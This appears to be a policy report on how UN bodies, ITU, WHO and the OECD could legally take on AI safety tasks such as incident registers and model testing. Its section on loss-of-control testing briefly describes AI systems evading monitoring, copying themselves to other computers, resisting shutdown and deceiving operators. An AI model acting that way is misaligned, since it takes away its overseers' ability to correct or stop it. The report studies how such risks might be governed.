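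The Assembly's recommendations had little effect in the 1960s, when a majority of its members wanted the World Bank, also a specialised agency, to stop lending to South Africa under apartheid and to Portugal, which still held colonies in Africa. In 1966 the Bank approved loans of $20 million to South Africa and $10 million to Portugal, according to *Early conflicts between the UN and the World Bank IMF tandem*, an article in International Viewpoint, a left-wing magazine hostile to the Bank. The Secretary-General consulted with the Bank about its South African loans, and the Assembly considered his report in 1967, according to the United Nations' *Questions Relating to Africa*. That November the Assembly appealed "once again" to all the agencies, and to the Bank and the International Monetary Fund in particular, to give Portugal no assistance.

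In December 1968 delegates had before them a paragraph in a United Nations committee report recommending that the Bank withdraw loans it had already granted. *U.N. Appeal To Specialized Agencies and International Institutions* (1969) notes that the Assembly adopted its next resolution on the subject on 18 December with 82 votes in favour. The Bank eventually stopped making new loans to both countries, which International Viewpoint attributes to further pressure.

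So persistent recommendations may move an agency, but they take years and the agency decides when to yield. The Bank was also unusually hard to move, because its members' votes depend on their shareholdings and the Assembly's majority counted for less there. Each ITU member has one vote, so a large Assembly majority would have a better chance of winning there, provided that the telecommunications ministries vote the same way as the diplomats in New York.

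If no existing agency suits the task, Article 59 lets the UN start negotiations for a new one. The founding treaty could name AI evaluation as the agency's purpose. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify the treaty, so this route is too slow to follow up a summit within a year or two.

### What the Security Council could add

The Security Council can legally bind governments that voted against a decision or had no vote on it. UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII sets out how the Council can use this power in an emergency. The Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or communications.

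Article 48 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council influence the specialised agencies through their member governments. Governments must carry out the Council's decisions directly and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies of which they are members". If the Council decided that ITU should collect reports of AI systems spreading across networks, it could oblige ITU's members to support the task in ITU's governing body, without having to instruct ITU itself.

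In principle, then, the Council could require every government to make developers on its territory report serious incidents, or to admit inspectors. It has imposed general duties of this kind before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups.

A Security Council resolution on AI would be harder to pass. It needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers, and either could block a text that bound its own companies. The Council would also have to find that AI threatens the peace, and governments that regard AI mainly as a source of growth or military advantage will be reluctant to say so. A serious incident might change their minds, but delegates would then have to draft the resolution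 in a hurry.

Taking the matter to the Council could also restrict the Assembly. Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Read literally, this rule could let a deadlocked Council hold up work that the Assembly was ready to start. The Assembly's powers are enough for a register, a scientific report or a testing office that depends on consent.

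### How far a mandate stretches

The UN Charter dates from 1945 and the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) from 1946, so neither mentions AI. Members who want an organisation to do something its treaty does not mention need to know how much they can read into the text. Most of the guidance comes from three advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, which do not bind governments but carry a good deal of weight.

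The earliest case followed attacks on UN personnel in 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such injuries, a power that the Charter does not mention. The International Court of Justice concluded in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that it could. The court held that the UN has the powers that its members gave it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". It reasoned that the UN could not do its work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries, and that UN staff would lose their independence if they had to rely on their own governments for protection.

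These are called implied powers, and they would matter in the daily running of an AI safety mandate. Suppose the Assembly orders the Secretariat to keep a register of AI incidents. Companies will probably send details only if the Secretariat can sign confidentiality agreements and protect trade secrets. Even if the resolution mentions neither, the staff could rely on the 1949 reasoning to do both, since the register would hardly work otherwise. They could not rely on it to test models, because a register can work without tests.

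The dispute behind *Certain Expenses* was about paying for peacekeeping. The General Assembly had set up a force in the Middle East in 1956 and funded another operation in the Congo. Some governments argued that only the Security Council could deal with spending on peace and security, so the Assembly could not make members pay. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It presumed that the UN acts within its powers when it takes action appropriate for one of its stated purposes.

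The judges of the International Court of Justice explained that national legal systems often have a procedure for testing whether a government act is valid, but the UN has none. When governments drafted the Charter, they rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret it, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". Even if the wrong organ had acted, the cost could still be an expense of the UN.

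An AI safety mandate from the Assembly has a solid legal basis because the UN's purposes include cooperation on international economic, social and humanitarian problems. A government that dislikes the mandate would struggle to show that AI falls outside those purposes, and would still owe its share of the cost. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears equal two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the Assembly.

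The third opinion went against the organisation. In May 1993 WHO's assembly voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges voted eleven to three not to answer. A specialised agency may ask only about matters within the scope of its activities, and they held that the legality of using nuclear weapons was outside the scope of WHO's.

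The judges accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity" and take preventive measures to protect people. But they pointed out that a nuclear weapon injures people in the same way whether or not its use is lawful, so a ruling on legality would not change what WHO had to do for the victims.

The judges then set out a more general limit, the "principle of speciality". A state can in principle take up any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it for a particular purpose, and whatever those powers necessarily imply. The judges also read WHO's constitution in the light of the UN system as a whole, in which the UN has general powers and each agency has a sector. WHO's sector is public health, and it may not encroach on the responsibilities of other parts of the system, such as the UN's responsibility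 for questions of force and disarmament.

WHO's supporters argued that its assembly had adopted the request by the required majority. The Court replied that a vote can follow the rules of procedure and still exceed the organisation's powers. The UN General Assembly had welcomed the request, but the Court treated this as political support, which could not widen WHO's powers. The General Assembly had meanwhile asked the Court a similar question of its own, which the Court did answer.

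For AI, this means that if an agency's authority to perform a task is in doubt, the mandate's sponsors have to connect the task to the agency's own treaty. More votes or a supportive UN resolution in New York cannot remove the doubt.

### Could ITU or WHO test frontier models for loss of control?

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. Testers evaluate a model for this risk by giving it tasks and watching whether it can, and does, evade monitoring, copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown. No court has applied the 1996 opinion to these evaluations, so the arguments must be made by analogy.

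WHO's case is stronger than it may appear. It may take preventive measures against the health effects of any hazardous activity, and its constitution allows "all necessary action" to attain its objective, the highest possible level of health for everyone. A model that escaped control might disable hospitals or help to create a dangerous pathogen, and prevention would be far better than treatment. A test result might also change what WHO does, which a ruling on legality in the nuclear case would not have done. If testers found that a model could design a pathogen, WHO would have good reason to warn health ministries.

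However, WHO argued from prevention in 1996 and lost. Its members had called prevention the only appropriate way to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. The judges answered that WHO may take only those preventive actions that fall within the functions in its constitution. They also noted that a WHO expert group had reported in 1987 that preventing nuclear war was the only approach to its health effects, but had left the political steps to others. The group proposed that WHO spread information about these effects and expand cooperation on health.

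A similar division of labour makes sense for AI. WHO can study what a failure would do to patients and health services, and can advise on tests for biological dangers, but whether a model deceives its operators is a question about software. If a possible effect on health were enough to give WHO authority, it could inspect dams, aircraft and banks as well. The judges rejected such reasoning because it would make the notion of a specialised agency "virtually meaningless".

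ITU's case depends on its connection to networks. The *International Telecommunications Convention*, a predecessor of ITU's present constitution, gave it the purpose of extending cooperation on "telecommunications of all kinds". Another predecessor, published by the FCDO (1961), included among ITU's purposes promoting measures for the safety of life through telecommunication services. People reach most frontier models over a network, and a model that copied itself from one data centre to another would also use one. ITU's supporters could add that no other agency has the job of testing models, so ITU would not be taking over another agency's work.

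But most of a loss-of-control test has little to do with telecommunications, and testers can run it on a single isolated computer. The 1961 text allowed ITU to undertake studies and make recommendations on "telecommunication matters", and its safety clause reads more naturally as referring to matters such as distress calls from ships. Bank payments also cross networks, yet nobody concludes that ITU should supervise banks. The lack of another agency does little to strengthen ITU's claim, because the Court sees the UN as having general powers and each agency as having powers limited to its sector. A sponsor would also need to check the purposes clause in ITU's present constitution, since the older wording no longer applies.

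ITU's members could strengthen the broad reading over time. The judges in 1996 were willing to consider how an organisation's members had applied its treaty. They found no relevant practice at WHO, and they refused to treat one contested resolution as proof that its members agreed. ITU's members have already adopted decisions on AI, and if they kept doing so for years without serious objection, ITU's work on AI would become harder to challenge. They would do well to begin with something plainly within ITU's field, such as a common format for network operators to report attacks by AI systems.

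On present evidence, the narrower reading is better for loss-of-control testing, although WHO has a reasonable claim to a part in testing for biological risks. A weak legal basis might not stop the work. The Court ruled on WHO's powers only because WHO had asked it a question, and if ITU's members voted to test models and nobody objected, ITU could presumably start. But a developer that did not want to hand over its model, or its government, could cite the 1996 opinion as a reason to refuse, and testers who depend on voluntary access need to avoid giving them that reason. An office created by the Assembly under Article 22 would be much less open to that objection, and it could still ask WHO for advice about pathogens and ITU for help with networks.

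## What the UN Secretary-General may start alone

The Secretary-General can act sooner than the General Assembly, which seldom creates an office until most members have agreed on a text. Reaching agreement can take years. António Guterres appointed an envoy on technology, found donors to pay the envoy's staff and convened a group of outside experts on AI, all without a vote and before the Assembly agreed to any permanent office for digital affairs. He did need the Assembly's vote to give that office a secure income.

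### Five articles of the Charter

The Secretary-General's powers come from Articles 97 to 101 of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 97 he is the UN's "chief administrative officer", so he runs the Secretariat and assigns work within it. Under Article 98 he performs other functions that the UN's main political organs entrust to him, which is how he receives most of his mandates. He must also report to the General Assembly every year on the UN's work, which lets him raise AI safety with all members without waiting for one of them to do so.

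Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General, on his own initiative, bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Secretaries-General rarely use this power. Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. He could use it to warn the Council that an AI model had escaped its operators' control, but he could not make the Council act. Governments on the Council can also raise the subject, as the United Kingdom did in July 2023 when it held the Council's first meeting on AI.

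Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and his staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. A government or foundation that pays for a study of AI testing may therefore choose the subject but not dictate the findings.

Under Article 101 the Secretary-General appoints the staff, but he must follow regulations that the Assembly sets. The members also control the number of posts in the regular budget.

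None of the five articles mentions envoys or expert panels. Successive Secretaries-General developed both through practice, and members have mostly accepted this. The usual legal argument is that a Secretary-General who must report on the UN's work and warn of threats has to be able to gather information about them. This is a good argument for an expert panel on AI, but a much weaker one for a permanent office with its own programme.

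### Whose agreement he needs

| What the Secretary-General wants to do | Whose agreement he needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene experts, publish proposals, offer advice | Nobody's, if existing staff or donors can cover the cost | Advisory body on AI, 2023 |
| Create a senior post with donors' money | An expert budget committee's, in most cases | Envoy on Technology, 2021 |
| Create a permanent office or posts in the regular budget | The General Assembly's | ODET, 2024 |
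| Give a specialised agency a task | The agency's, under the rules its own members set | None; he can only ask |

The Secretary-General could, on his own authority, invite the companies that signed the Seoul commitments to a meeting, ask a panel to define a serious AI incident, or publish a model form for reporting one, though nobody would have to attend the meeting or use the form.

Members closely guard their control over posts and money. In a draft resolution on the 2026 budget, the UN General Assembly (2026) reaffirmed that it analyses and approves both through its Fifth Committee, the budget committee in which every member has a seat. Delegates first read the advice of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a smaller group of experts whom the Assembly elects. They can reject this advice but often follow it.

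Officials apply the same division to UN80, the reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025. Guy Ryder, who leads it, said in June 2026 that 19 draft resolutions would have to go to the Assembly, the Security Council or other intergovernmental bodies in the following months. Guterres would take the measures within his own powers anyway and keep member states informed, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

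The Secretary-General has to rely on persuasion with the specialised agencies. He sits on the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) with the heads of 12 funds and programmes, 15 specialised agencies and three related organisations, as listed in ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The heads work by agreement. If the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) declines to take on AI incident reporting, the Secretary-General can raise the matter again at the next meeting or ask a friendly government to propose it to ITU's members.

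### Starting with donors' money

The Secretary-General may accept voluntary contributions, so an initiative can begin before members approve a budget for it. The UN's Financial Regulations, which the General Assembly adopts, allow this if the gift's purpose is consistent with the UN's policies, aims and activities. If accepting the gift would directly or indirectly commit the UN to further spending, he first needs the consent of the appropriate authority. He can hold the money in a trust fund, which keeps it separate from members' compulsory contributions and ties it to a stated purpose.

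Since 1980 the Assembly has also required the Secretary-General to get ACABQ's agreement before he creates donor-funded posts at director level or above, unless an intergovernmental body already reviews them. An envoy at Under-Secretary-General rank is well above that level.

The programme planning rules, however, require the Secretariat's programme to translate members' mandates into activities, so a trust fund cannot make up for a missing mandate. In practice this requirement is loose, because so many mandates are in force that a competent official can usually find one that fits.

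Donors' money is quick to arrange but hard to rely on, as the accounts of the Envoy's office show. Between January 2021 and 20 November 2024 the office received $5.27 million, according to ACABQ, or roughly $1.35 million a year. The European Union gave $1.79 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American funder of work on AI and data, gave $1.5 million, together more than 60 per cent of the total. At the end of November 2024, two of the office's eleven positions were vacant, and three of its nine staff were junior professional officers, whose salaries governments usually pay.

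If either large donor had withdrawn, the office would have had to shrink. Article 100 forbids donors to give instructions, but an office head who has to renew two big grants will have a fair idea of what the donors want. Governments that worry about rich countries or technology money steering the UN's work on AI have reason to, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### From the Roadmap to a permanent office

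Guterres first announced in his 2018 strategy on new technologies that he meant to appoint a technology envoy. In June 2019 an outside panel he had convened suggested what the envoy might do. The UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* quotes the panel's suggestions, including "light-touch coordination" of the many parties involved and help in getting them to comply with agreed norms.

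In 2020 Guterres published his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which set out the envoy's functions and proposed an advisory body on AI. The first envoy took office in 2021. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat who had helped run the 2019 panel's secretariat, took over in 2022.

The advisory body followed in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Guterres chose its 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, and Gill's office supported their work. Because the body could only advise, it did not need the General Assembly's approval. It began work within weeks, while an intergovernmental committee might have needed that time for procedural matters such as electing a chair.

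The advisory body published its final report in September 2024, shortly before members adopted the Global Digital Compact. The body's influence on the Compact is hard to measure. The first draft of the Compact, from that April, already included a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but the advisory body had circulated an interim report by then. The body at least gave delegations without their own AI specialists something to read before they negotiated.

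In the Compact, members asked Guterres to propose an office that would build on the Envoy's office and incorporate its activities and resources. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* lists what the proposal had to cover: functions, structure, location, mandate renewal, resources and staffing. Members could still reject the proposal, but it would build on an office that Guterres had started without their vote. His representatives told ACABQ that negotiators had understood the wording of the request to imply a proposal for continuing the Envoy's existing functions.

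CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, published by a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, dates the proposal to 8 November 2024 and lists five functions for the office:

- act as the UN's advocate and contact point for digital cooperation;
- run policy discussions with governments, companies and others;
- advise the UN's leadership on technology;
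- strengthen coordination across the UN system;
- support the follow-up to the Compact.

The first three functions came directly from the Envoy's office. None of the five mentions testing AI models or collecting incident reports, so a summit that wanted ODET to do either would need a new instruction from the Assembly or a broad reading of the last function.

The Secretary-General's representatives argued that no existing body had a broad enough mandate to coordinate the work, and that small delegations needed a first point of contact. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion. They also told ACABQ that a dozen UN bodies already worked on digital cooperation, and that a 2021 survey had received more than 500 submissions about digital activities from over 40 bodies. They described the new office's role as "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

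ACABQ supported funding six existing posts from the regular budget instead of donors' money but advised against all ten proposed new posts. It recommended building up the office in phases and called for a full mapping of existing coordination arrangements to avoid duplication.

| ODET in 2025 | Guterres's request | ACABQ's advice | Assembly's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts moved to the regular budget | 6 | 6 | 6 |
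| New posts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular-budget money | $2,691,700 | Reduce to match the posts | $1,543,000 |

In the Fifth Committee, the British delegate expressed disappointment at the cuts ACABQ had recommended to the wider package for the whole Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed. The American delegate supported the Pact but deeply regretted that the budget report had arrived so late in the session, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. ACABQ's report was then available only in English, and delegates had a few days left to consider it. In those conditions, most of them will probably accept the experts' figures.

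The UN General Assembly created ODET on 24 December 2024 in a long resolution on budget matters, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), which it adopted without a vote. It approved 57 per cent of the money Guterres had requested for the office. The sum is close to what donors had been giving the Envoy's office each year, so the decision provided stability more than growth. One of the six posts was for the head of the office.

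The cuts fell heavily on coordination, which members had stressed in the Compact. Guterres had planned a three-person coordination unit in Geneva, close to ITU and several other agencies. The Assembly did not approve ten posts, including two of the unit's three. That left only the team lead, unless donors paid for more staff.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2025) announced on 1 January that it had a "strengthened mandate", with AI governance among its concerns. This was a fair description of its authority. In the UN budget document for 2026, Guterres proposed additional resources for ODET and regular-budget money for his Special Envoy for Future Generations. But members were cutting elsewhere, and the budget they approved in December 2025 had almost 19 per cent fewer staff posts across the Secretariat, according to *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects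 Deep Cuts*, by the Canadian research institute IISD.

### Two earlier initiatives

Kofi Annan started the UN Global Compact, which is separate from the Global Digital Compact, without first asking member states to vote on it. He proposed it to business leaders in Davos in January 1999 and launched it in July 2000. Companies that join promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and (since 2004) corruption, and to report on their progress. Voluntary contributions paid for its office.

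Critics accused the UN of lending its reputation to companies without checking their conduct. Member states approved the Compact gradually and in general terms. In December 2000 they adopted the first of a series of resolutions on partnerships with business, and in later ones they recognised the work of the Compact's office. In 2010 the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's watchdog, complained that the office still lacked a clear mandate and recommended that the General Assembly provide one. By then the Compact had thousands of participants, and closing it would have been awkward.

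Ban Ki-moon met more resistance over his Special Adviser on the responsibility to protect. At a summit in 2005, governments had accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide and other mass atrocities, and that other states might act through the Security Council if a state manifestly failed to do so. Ban informed the Council in August 2007 that he planned to appoint an adviser, and in February 2008 he named Edward Luck, an American scholar. Cuba and several other governments objected in the Fifth Committee, arguing that members had agreed only to continue discussing the concept, so Ban had no mandate to create a post for it.

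The Assembly held a debate in 2009 and adopted a short resolution that took note of Ban's report and promised further discussion. The adviser's position survived, although Cuba proposed removing its funding in several later budget negotiations and lost the vote each time.

Ban arguably had a better legal starting point than Annan, because heads of state had endorsed the concept more than two years before he filled the post, while Annan had no comparable text. But Annan made requests only of companies that volunteered, whereas some governments feared that Ban's adviser would help justify military intervention against them. Member states' reactions seem to depend more on how an initiative might affect them than on how it began.

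Few governments would object to a panel on AI safety testing methods, but an adviser who publicly assessed whether the United States or China was properly controlling its AI developers would soon face the kind of opposition Luck did, and from governments with far more influence over the budget.

Even a largely uncontroversial initiative can wait a long time for secure funding. The UN Alliance of Civilizations, which Annan launched in 2005 with the backing of Spain and Turkey, promotes dialogue between cultures and religions. Voluntary contributions funded the post of its head until the UN General Assembly moved it to the regular budget with effect from April 2025. The Envoy's office took only about four years to get regular-budget funding, probably because members had a new agreement to carry out.

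### The objections of March 2026

By 2026 some governments were objecting to the Secretariat's influence over mandates in general. Their objections arose over resolution 80/251, which covers how members create, carry out and review mandates. Among other things, the resolution gave the Secretary-General the job of identifying inactive and duplicated mandates for members to consider.

Russia proposed an amendment under which only states could initiate reviews. Its delegate objected that under the Charter the Secretary-General "does not have that role and that function". Nicaragua's delegates complained that members were using the Secretariat as "a filter or evaluator" of mandates, a function they said belonged to governments. Norway blocked the Russian amendment with a motion to take no action, and Egypt called such motions undemocratic. The Russian and Nicaraguan statements appear in ZENIT's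 *UN Members to Lose Power to Secretary General* (2026), an article by a conservative advocacy group that shares the critics' alarm.

The resolution passed on 31 March by 168 votes to 4. *UN80*, by the Geneva-based human rights organisation ISHR, reports that China, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Cuba, among others, endorsed the text but wanted member states to have more control over the process. Their position may matter more for AI than Russia's vote. China can accept a Secretariat that prepares options, but it will watch closely what the Secretariat does with them.

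Supporters replied that members remained in charge. Guterres and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, described the adoption as the start of a process led by member states. In the automated record in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), the Solomon Islands delegate, speaking for Pacific island countries, said that every extra report and overlapping mandate burdens small missions, so a public register of mandates and short concept notes for new ones would help them take part. Zambia's delegate made a similar point. Uruguay supported the text but asked for line-by-line negotiation where consensus needed it, and for each mandate to be reviewed in the body that created it.

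The supporters are right about the law. Article 98 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to entrust functions to the Secretary-General, and the Assembly did so here by an overwhelming vote. His recommendations go to a working group of member states, which can ignore them.

The critics have a better case about influence. Most delegations cannot study thousands of mandates, so they will tend to work from whatever list the Secretariat gives them. Something similar happened with ODET, when the Secretariat told members that coordination was lacking and then proposed its own office to provide it. In that case, ACABQ acted as a check by asking for evidence and cutting the request. An AI safety mandate could include a similar check by requiring the Secretary-General to publish the options he rejected and the views of affected agencies.

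### What passes to the next Secretary-General

Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and could end some of these initiatives more easily than others. The Assembly established ODET, which has regular-budget posts, so a new Secretary-General could change its head and priorities but would need members' agreement to abolish it. An envoy's post or a panel created by the Secretary-General alone can end when the appointments expire. The trust fund may still hold money, but donors often wait to see what a new Secretary-General wants before they renew a grant.

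Guterres's review of inactive and duplicated mandates is due at the end of December 2026, and the working group is to consider it by the end of March. His successor will therefore have to explain Guterres's recommendations. Members also plan a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, and the Geneva AI summit is in June.

Suppose the Swiss hosts want work on a common definition of an AI incident to begin as soon as the summit ends. The new Secretary-General could convene a panel that summer with Swiss money and existing ODET staff, and have a draft ready for the Assembly's autumn session. The hosts would do well to secure the money and a written reply from the new Secretary-General before the summit opens, since a promise from Guterres would not bind his successor. They would also need a member state willing to put the draft to the Assembly, because a panel's definition would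 not oblige anyone to keep a register.

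## Bringing a task to organisations the UN cannot instruct

An organisation that the UN cannot instruct takes on a task when its own members vote for it, or when its staff can fit the task under something the members approved earlier. A summit's organisers therefore need at least one friendly government inside the organisation, willing to put the request forward and argue for it through months of committee meetings. The procedure is much the same everywhere:

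1. Read the purpose clause in the founding treaty and connect the task to it, since an agency has only the powers its members gave it. If an older resolution already covers part of the task, the sponsors may not need a new one.
2. Find out which body can decide, when it next meets and when it stops accepting proposals.
3. Recruit sponsors from several regions, and check that the ministry that sends the delegates agrees with the ministry that went to the summit.
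4. Table a text that instructs the organisation's staff to do something by a date.
5. Find the money before the vote, in the organisation's budget or from a donor.

A good proposal can fail because it comes too late. For its 2026 conference, which opened in Doha on 9 November, ITU set 19 October as the firm deadline for contributions. But by July the RCC, a regional group made up mostly of former Soviet states, was already discussing draft proposals, including one on the opportunities and risks of AI (RCC, 2026). A government that had its idea in September would have met the deadline but missed its neighbours' discussions, where proposals win much of their support.

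### The OECD and the G7's code of conduct

The OECD took about fifteen months to turn a G7 promise into a working system. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks on advanced AI, at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing for risks before release, watching for incidents afterwards, protecting models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The leaders also promised to develop ways of monitoring the code in consultation with the OECD and others.

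The OECD could start quickly because the task was close to what it already did. Under its 1960 founding convention, it aims to promote economic growth and world trade, and its members have long read these aims broadly enough to include education, tax and digital policy. It adopted its AI principles in 2019, and by the time the G7 needed help, it had a committee that dealt with AI and staff who knew the companies.

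If the G7 had needed a formal act, it would have had to persuade every OECD member to agree or abstain. Under the convention, the council may adopt binding decisions and non-binding recommendations, both of which normally require the agreement of all members. A country that abstains does not block the act, but the act does not apply to it. The OECD had 38 members when the monitoring began, seven of them in the G7, so 31 other governments could in principle have objected. They had little reason to, because the companies would answer the questions and could refuse to take part.

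Members pay for the core budget under a formula based largely on the size of their economies, and the United States pays the largest share. Some programmes have separate budgets that only the participating countries pay into. Governments can also give money for a particular project, which is the usual way to add work midway through a two-year programme. The next programme covers 2027 and 2028, so a government that brings a request from the Geneva summit in June 2027 should expect to bring a grant as well.

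In 2024, under Italy's presidency of the G7, officials and the OECD wrote a questionnaire based on the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Thirteen companies promised to complete the first round. Seven were Japanese, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank, and six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. No European or Canadian company was among them, although European and Canadian leaders had endorsed the code. Japan had started the process and continued to promote it, which probably explains why so many Japanese companies signed up.

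The first reports appeared in April 2025, and twenty organisations had published one by the time the OECD analysed them that September. The companies answer questions under seven headings:

- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage risks and protect their systems;
- what they tell the public about their models;
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents;
- how they mark AI-generated content;
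- what safety research they fund;
- what they do for wider human interests.

The OECD's analysts found that larger technology companies tended to describe more developed practices and that tools for marking content were still at an early stage.

The reporting lacks much of what a regulator would need. The OECD publishes companies' answers without verifying them. Because the questions are open-ended, two companies can describe their tests in ways that cannot be compared. A company can also answer every question without naming a level of risk at which it would stop development, although companies had promised at Seoul to set such a level. Developers can choose not to submit a report at all, and no Chinese developer took part in the first round.

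Even so, this is the only arrangement so far in which a permanent international organisation collects AI companies' accounts of their safety practices under common headings in one public place. A sponsor who wanted more could ask the OECD's members to add a question on thresholds or to have staff check a sample of answers. Adding a question would cost little, but checking answers would require more staff and might lead some companies to stop reporting.

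The OECD's membership, which includes neither China nor India, is a harder problem to fix. In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments. The merger brought India into that work, but not China.

### What ITU may do under its constitution

Almost every government is a member of ITU, and the companies that run the world's networks also take part in its work. Article 1 of its constitution keeps the older treaties' purpose of extending cooperation on telecommunications, and adds another, to promote a broader approach to telecommunications in the information economy. The addition helps a sponsor a little, but ITU's claim to test AI models is still weak because the constitution defines telecommunication as the transmission, emission or reception of signals.

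ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all the members every four years. ITU (2026) explains in its training material for delegates that the conference sets general policies for fulfilling the purposes in Article 1, adopts the strategic and financial plans and elects the leadership. It can also amend the constitution, but only with the support of two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote, so plans for an AI safety task should not depend on an amendment.

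The conference adopted its first resolution on AI, Resolution 214, in Bucharest in 2022. Its title pairs AI technologies with telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICT), and that pairing has shaped the work since. ITU's standards assembly adopted a resolution on AI in 2024, and its development conference adopted another in Baku in 2025.

The Baku resolution shows what a good sponsor does. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, Egypt's communications ministry proposed the text, presented it to the other members and dealt with objections from regional groups and individual countries. Egypt was then due to chair the study group on digital transformation, so it could follow the work it had started. The article confusingly calls the outcome a "binding recommendation". The resolution tasks ITU's development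 staff with providing technical assistance and training for poorer countries, but it does not oblige any government to regulate AI.

### What ITU has done with its resolutions

In 2025, ITU staff reviewed more than 100 AI activities across the organisation and decided which to expand, maintain or end, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General submitted to the Council in March. The largest is AI for Good, a programme whose annual summit drew over 11,000 participants in 2025, when it was held with a related UN event. Staff also run training courses, help governments assess their readiness for AI and support more than 470 AI standards and related publications, some still in development.

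Most of this concerns spreading the benefits of AI or using it to run networks. The standards include tools for managing 5G networks, methods for predicting speech quality on calls and a way to assess AI's environmental impact. The Secretary-General's account includes no testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) comes up once, as a subject for an academic advisory group.

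One part of the standards work does come close to AI safety. ITU's security group, Study Group 17, has begun drafting standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. The drafts cover threats to and from these agents, trust frameworks and identity management. If a rogue agent were moving through other people's computers, operators would need to know which agent it was and who was running it. A common method of identifying agents would help, and developing one falls plainly within ITU's field.

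A government can build on this without waiting for a world conference, because members and participating companies can propose a new standard by submitting a contribution to a study group. The standard would be voluntary unless governments wrote it into law. This is probably the best route for a request such as a common format for reporting attacks by AI agents.

### The Doha conference of November 2026

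ITU's members met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. ITU has 194 member states, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026), and 179 of them took part. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reported that they agreed by consensus to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and help developing countries build AI skills. The standards and best practices are meant to make ICT more efficient and resilient. Of the participating states, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal outcome, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026).

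These priorities reach a little beyond telecommunications. Training teachers or civil servants to use AI need not involve networks, and members also supported AI in smart cities. On safety, though, members stayed close to telecommunications. Engineers usually call a system secure when outsiders cannot break into it, which does not cover a model that deceives its own operators. In the priorities that IT-Online lists, the risks of new technologies appear only under the safe use of ICT by children, although the former Soviet states had discussed a proposal on AI's risks in July.

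At a policy forum in the Bahamas in September, governments, companies and other participants adopted five non-binding opinions to help build consensus before Doha. None was specifically about AI. They covered digital divides, the environment, resilience, space connectivity and innovation, according to IT-Online's *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* (2026).

For anyone hoping to use the Doha outcome, the paragraphs to look for in the Final Acts are those that instruct the Secretary-General, the Council or the heads of ITU's bureaux, because these assign the work. A broad reference to secure AI in the opening paragraphs would help a sponsor argue that a later request is within ITU's field, but it would not allow staff to spend much.

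### What ITU's Council can do before 2030

The next Plenipotentiary Conference is in India in 2030. Until then, the ITU Council of 48 member states governs the organisation. It oversees activities and policies, manages working groups and prepares the next strategic and financial plans. In a proposal to ITU on a different subject, Russia said that a conference resolution usually sets goals for four years, while the Council can update its own resolutions every year to deal with new problems.

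Within the policy agreed in Doha, the ITU Council could set up a working group on AI incidents that affect networks. It could also ask the Secretary-General for a study or move money left over from an earlier budget, but it cannot change ITU's purposes.

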